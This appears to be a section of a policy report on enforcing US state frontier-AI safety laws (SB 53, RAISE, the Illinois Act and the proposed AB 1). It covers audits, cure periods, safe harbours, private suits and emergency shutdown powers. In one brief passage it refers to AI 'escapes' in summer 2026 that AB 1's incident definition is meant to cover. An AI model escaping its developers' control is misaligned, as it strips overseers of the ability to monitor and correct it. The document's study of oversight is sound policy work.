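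The attorneys general looked much more even-handed after Uber's data breach. In 2016, hackers took data on 57 million riders and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and concealed the breach for a year. In 2018, all 50 states and the District of Columbia settled with the company for $148 million. Attorneys general from both parties treated the concealment as a serious wrong, which is encouraging for laws that depend on prompt incident reports. But they could act only because Uber's new management had disclosed the breach.

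The record is worse where officials have to check whether a disclosure is true. Shen and colleagues' main example is American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later gave up random checks, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Those agencies faced hundreds of thousands of claims, whereas the frontier laws cover a handful of companies. But a laboratory can measure the vitamins in juice without the maker's help, while an investigator needs Alder's records to learn how it tested a model.

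Officials may also concentrate on breaches that are easy to prove. California's privacy agency has brought cases against data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, for failing to register and pay a fee. DIGIT could easily bring similar cases against frontier developers. Those cases would show that DIGIT was active, but not whether any developer had followed its safety framework.

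Shen and colleagues propose three conditions for effective enforcement: one agency with primary responsibility, adequate resources for that agency, and penalties that match the scale of the violation. All three frontier laws meet the first condition. California's law is the weakest on resources because it creates no fee. Whether the penalties are large enough depends on how courts count violations.

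### Guidance, binding rules and safe harbours

Publishing guidance is the easiest way to make enforcement more predictable. In a 2016 report on data breaches, California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, wrote that a company lacked reasonable security if it failed to apply the relevant controls from a list of 20. Bonta could similarly publish how his office would count violations of SB 53 and what would make one severe.

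Guidance would also make biased enforcement easier to detect, because a company could compare how it was treated with the published policy. The main weakness of guidance is that the next attorney general can withdraw it. Some developers might also treat it as the most they have to do.

The Carnegie study identifies early choices that guidance could explain, including how much detail frameworks should contain and how officials should sort information about incidents. Singer and colleagues expect these choices to shape California's risk management for years. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in these choices. Michael Chen now works at Cal OES, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the state's earlier working group, works at Anthropic.

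Binding rules last longer than guidance and apply to officials as well as companies, but only New York's DIGIT has broad power to make them. Rules suit questions with definite answers, such as when a reporting deadline starts. They take longer to write and change, and companies may follow the wording while ignoring the purpose.

Legislators can also limit discretion by writing a numerical threshold into the law. While SB 53 was before the legislature, they raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly (2025). This exempted a group of smaller companies from the penalty clause, regardless of an attorney general's opinion of them. The drawback is that the state cannot use the clause against a reckless company with revenue of $400 million.

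A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it follows a recognised standard. Ohio's 2018 data security law gives companies a defence against certain lawsuits after a breach if they can prove that they followed a recognised security framework. The federal substitutes that Morrison Foerster describe work partly in this way for frontier developers.

Safe harbours make the law more predictable but can protect a company that follows an outdated standard. If Alder followed an approved testing method that everyone knew had stopped working, the state might be unable to act. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* therefore argues that compliance with a federal system should create no immunity or presumption against liability under other state laws. Ohio's approach is a reasonable compromise for claims about poor security but would not suit claims about false statements, because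 a company can follow a testing standard and still lie about the results.

### Notice and time to correct

When California's consumer privacy law took effect in 2020, it required the attorney general to give a business 30 days to correct a violation before suing. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office reported in July 2021 that 75% of the businesses it had notified corrected the problem in time. The other 25% were still within their 30 days or under investigation. Sephora, a cosmetics retailer, did not correct its alleged violations in time and paid $1.2 million in 2022.

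The figure comes from the office that sent the notices, but it suggests that many companies comply once they are told of a mistake. Most of these mistakes were probably easy to fix, such as a missing link on a website. Voters nevertheless approved a change that, starting in 2023, ended the automatic 30 days and let officials decide whether to give companies time to fix mistakes.

SB 53 gives developers no such period. A short one would make sense for a missing item in a framework or an incomplete transparency report, but little sense for a model that Alder has already released without a promised test, because a later test cannot undo the risk people faced in the meantime. A period to fix violations could also remove any reason to comply before receiving a notice. Limiting it to paperwork errors in a company's first breach would avoid most of these problems.

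### Independent audits

Audits address neglect more directly than any other measure because they give officials evidence. In the earlier example, a good audit might raise the chance of discovering Alder's skipped test from 10% to 80%. If the attorney general still sued and won the maximum penalty in half of the cases discovered, Alder's chance of paying it would rise from 5% to 40%, just enough for Alder to break even. If the attorney general never sued, the audit would add no penalty, though publishing the result would still put pressure on both the company and the attorney general.

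Audits incur fees, take up the time of scarce safety staff, and could leak secrets or give false reassurance. Auditors may also be scarce, as Frazier warned about the first RAISE text. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

California passed two laws in 2026 that could increase the supply of independent AI auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) explains that an earlier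 version of AB 1405 set minimum standards for audits required by other state laws. A registry could therefore exclude unqualified auditors, but another law would have to require frontier developers to hire registered ones.

### Public reports on enforcement

The three frontier laws require yearly reports on incidents and employees' disclosures, but these reports need not include how many complaints an attorney general received, how many inquiries the office opened, or why it closed them. Without those figures, the public cannot tell whether an office investigated the complaints and found no breach or never read them.

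Connecticut's privacy law offers a model. It required the attorney general to report how many notices of violation the office had issued, what they concerned, and how many companies had fixed the problem. California also publishes the notices that companies send to people after large data breaches, so outsiders can see at least some of the breaches that officials know about.

A similar report for SB 53 would help with both partiality and neglect. It would cost little to produce, but reporting an open inquiry could damage a company that had done nothing wrong, even if the report did not name it. The attorney general could reduce that risk by reporting inquiries only after they close, perhaps a year later. The 26 attorneys general asked Congress for incident response "with public findings", so they could not easily object to publishing findings from their own work.

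### Private lawsuits

Private lawsuits reduce neglect because they allow a law to be enforced even when an official decides not to sue. Under Illinois's biometric law, which allows such suits, Facebook agreed to pay $650 million over face recognition in photographs, while the similar Texas law was still unused. Private enforcement can also become very expensive. The Illinois law allows $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's highest court held that a restaurant chain could commit a separate violation every time an employee scanned a finger. The company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The following year, legislators limited each person to one recovery.

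Private lawsuits would leave frontier developers with the same uncertainty about counting, but with thousands of possible plaintiffs instead of three attorneys general. Private lawyers would have less reason than a public official to overlook small mistakes, so enforcement would be much less predictable. Private lawsuits also might not fill the most important gap, because if Alder secretly skips a test and nothing goes wrong, it has injured nobody in particular. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, and they cannot collect civil penalties.

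Competitors may be better placed to sue, since they have expertise and can lose customers to a rival that lies about safety. Federal law lets companies sue over false advertising. In 2014 the US Supreme Court allowed POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, to sue Coca-Cola over the label of a competing drink, though a jury later sided with Coca-Cola. Such suits could expose false claims in advertisements, but a developer has no reason to sue over a bad practice it shares with its rivals.

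### California's proposal for auditors inside companies

In their Carnegie study, Singer and colleagues treat SB 53 as a first step. They recommend that California improve its ability to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. On 18 November 2026, Newsom's administration went further, recommending that the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing at every stage from training to release, and have the power to shut down a model in an emergency.

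Legislators introduced a bill along these lines, AB 1, on 7 December. It would amend SB 53 and place "embedded evaluators" inside large frontier developers, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The state would assign the evaluators, whereas developers will choose their own auditors under the Illinois Act. An evaluator at Alder could in principle notice a missing test before a release, without waiting for a yearly audit.

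| Subject | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for a frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Test for a large developer | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier research and development |
| Independent oversight | None | Evaluators whom the state assigns |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 24 hours |
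| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Emergency power over a model | None | Cal OES could order a company to suspend training, use or release |

The lower computing threshold comes from *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed reading of the bill. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects legislators to fix its technical problems. The new test for size could also cover Birch AI, whatever its revenue, if it spent enough of its investors' money on research.

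AB 1 would do more about neglect than any of the three existing laws. Its wider definition of an incident is meant to cover escapes like those of summer 2026, and the evaluators would give officials regular evidence. But evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to share its outlook. Moving them between companies would help, though developers would worry about their secrets. The state would also have to find enough experts who did not depend on the industry for their next job.

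The bill would also let officials issue emergency orders, a much more powerful form of discretion. Alder takes in about $8 million a day, so an order that took all its models offline for ten days could cost it some $80 million in revenue, far more than a $1 million penalty. The company could contest a mistaken lawsuit before paying a penalty, but a mistaken shutdown would harm it immediately. Clear grounds, a short time limit and quick review by a judge would therefore matter more for emergency orders than for penalties.

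Bonta is sponsoring the bill while suing OpenAI. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes him calling the bill "vitally needed". OpenAI might cite his support as evidence of hostility, but the bill would bind its competitors too, and assigning evaluators to every large developer would make it harder to single one out.

Bonta also sponsors SB 27, a companion bill by State Senator Josh Becker. It would make developers report monthly how they divide their computing power between doing research, serving customers and reducing risk. Cal OES could then limit the computing power they use for frontier research or delay their internal use of a model that automates AI research. Those decisions would require officials to judge how fast the technology should advance, a far broader question than whether a company kept a promise.

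Newsweek notes that the Great American AI Act, as drafted, could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements on testing and controlling development. The California bills also need a new governor's signature, because Newsom leaves office in January 2027.
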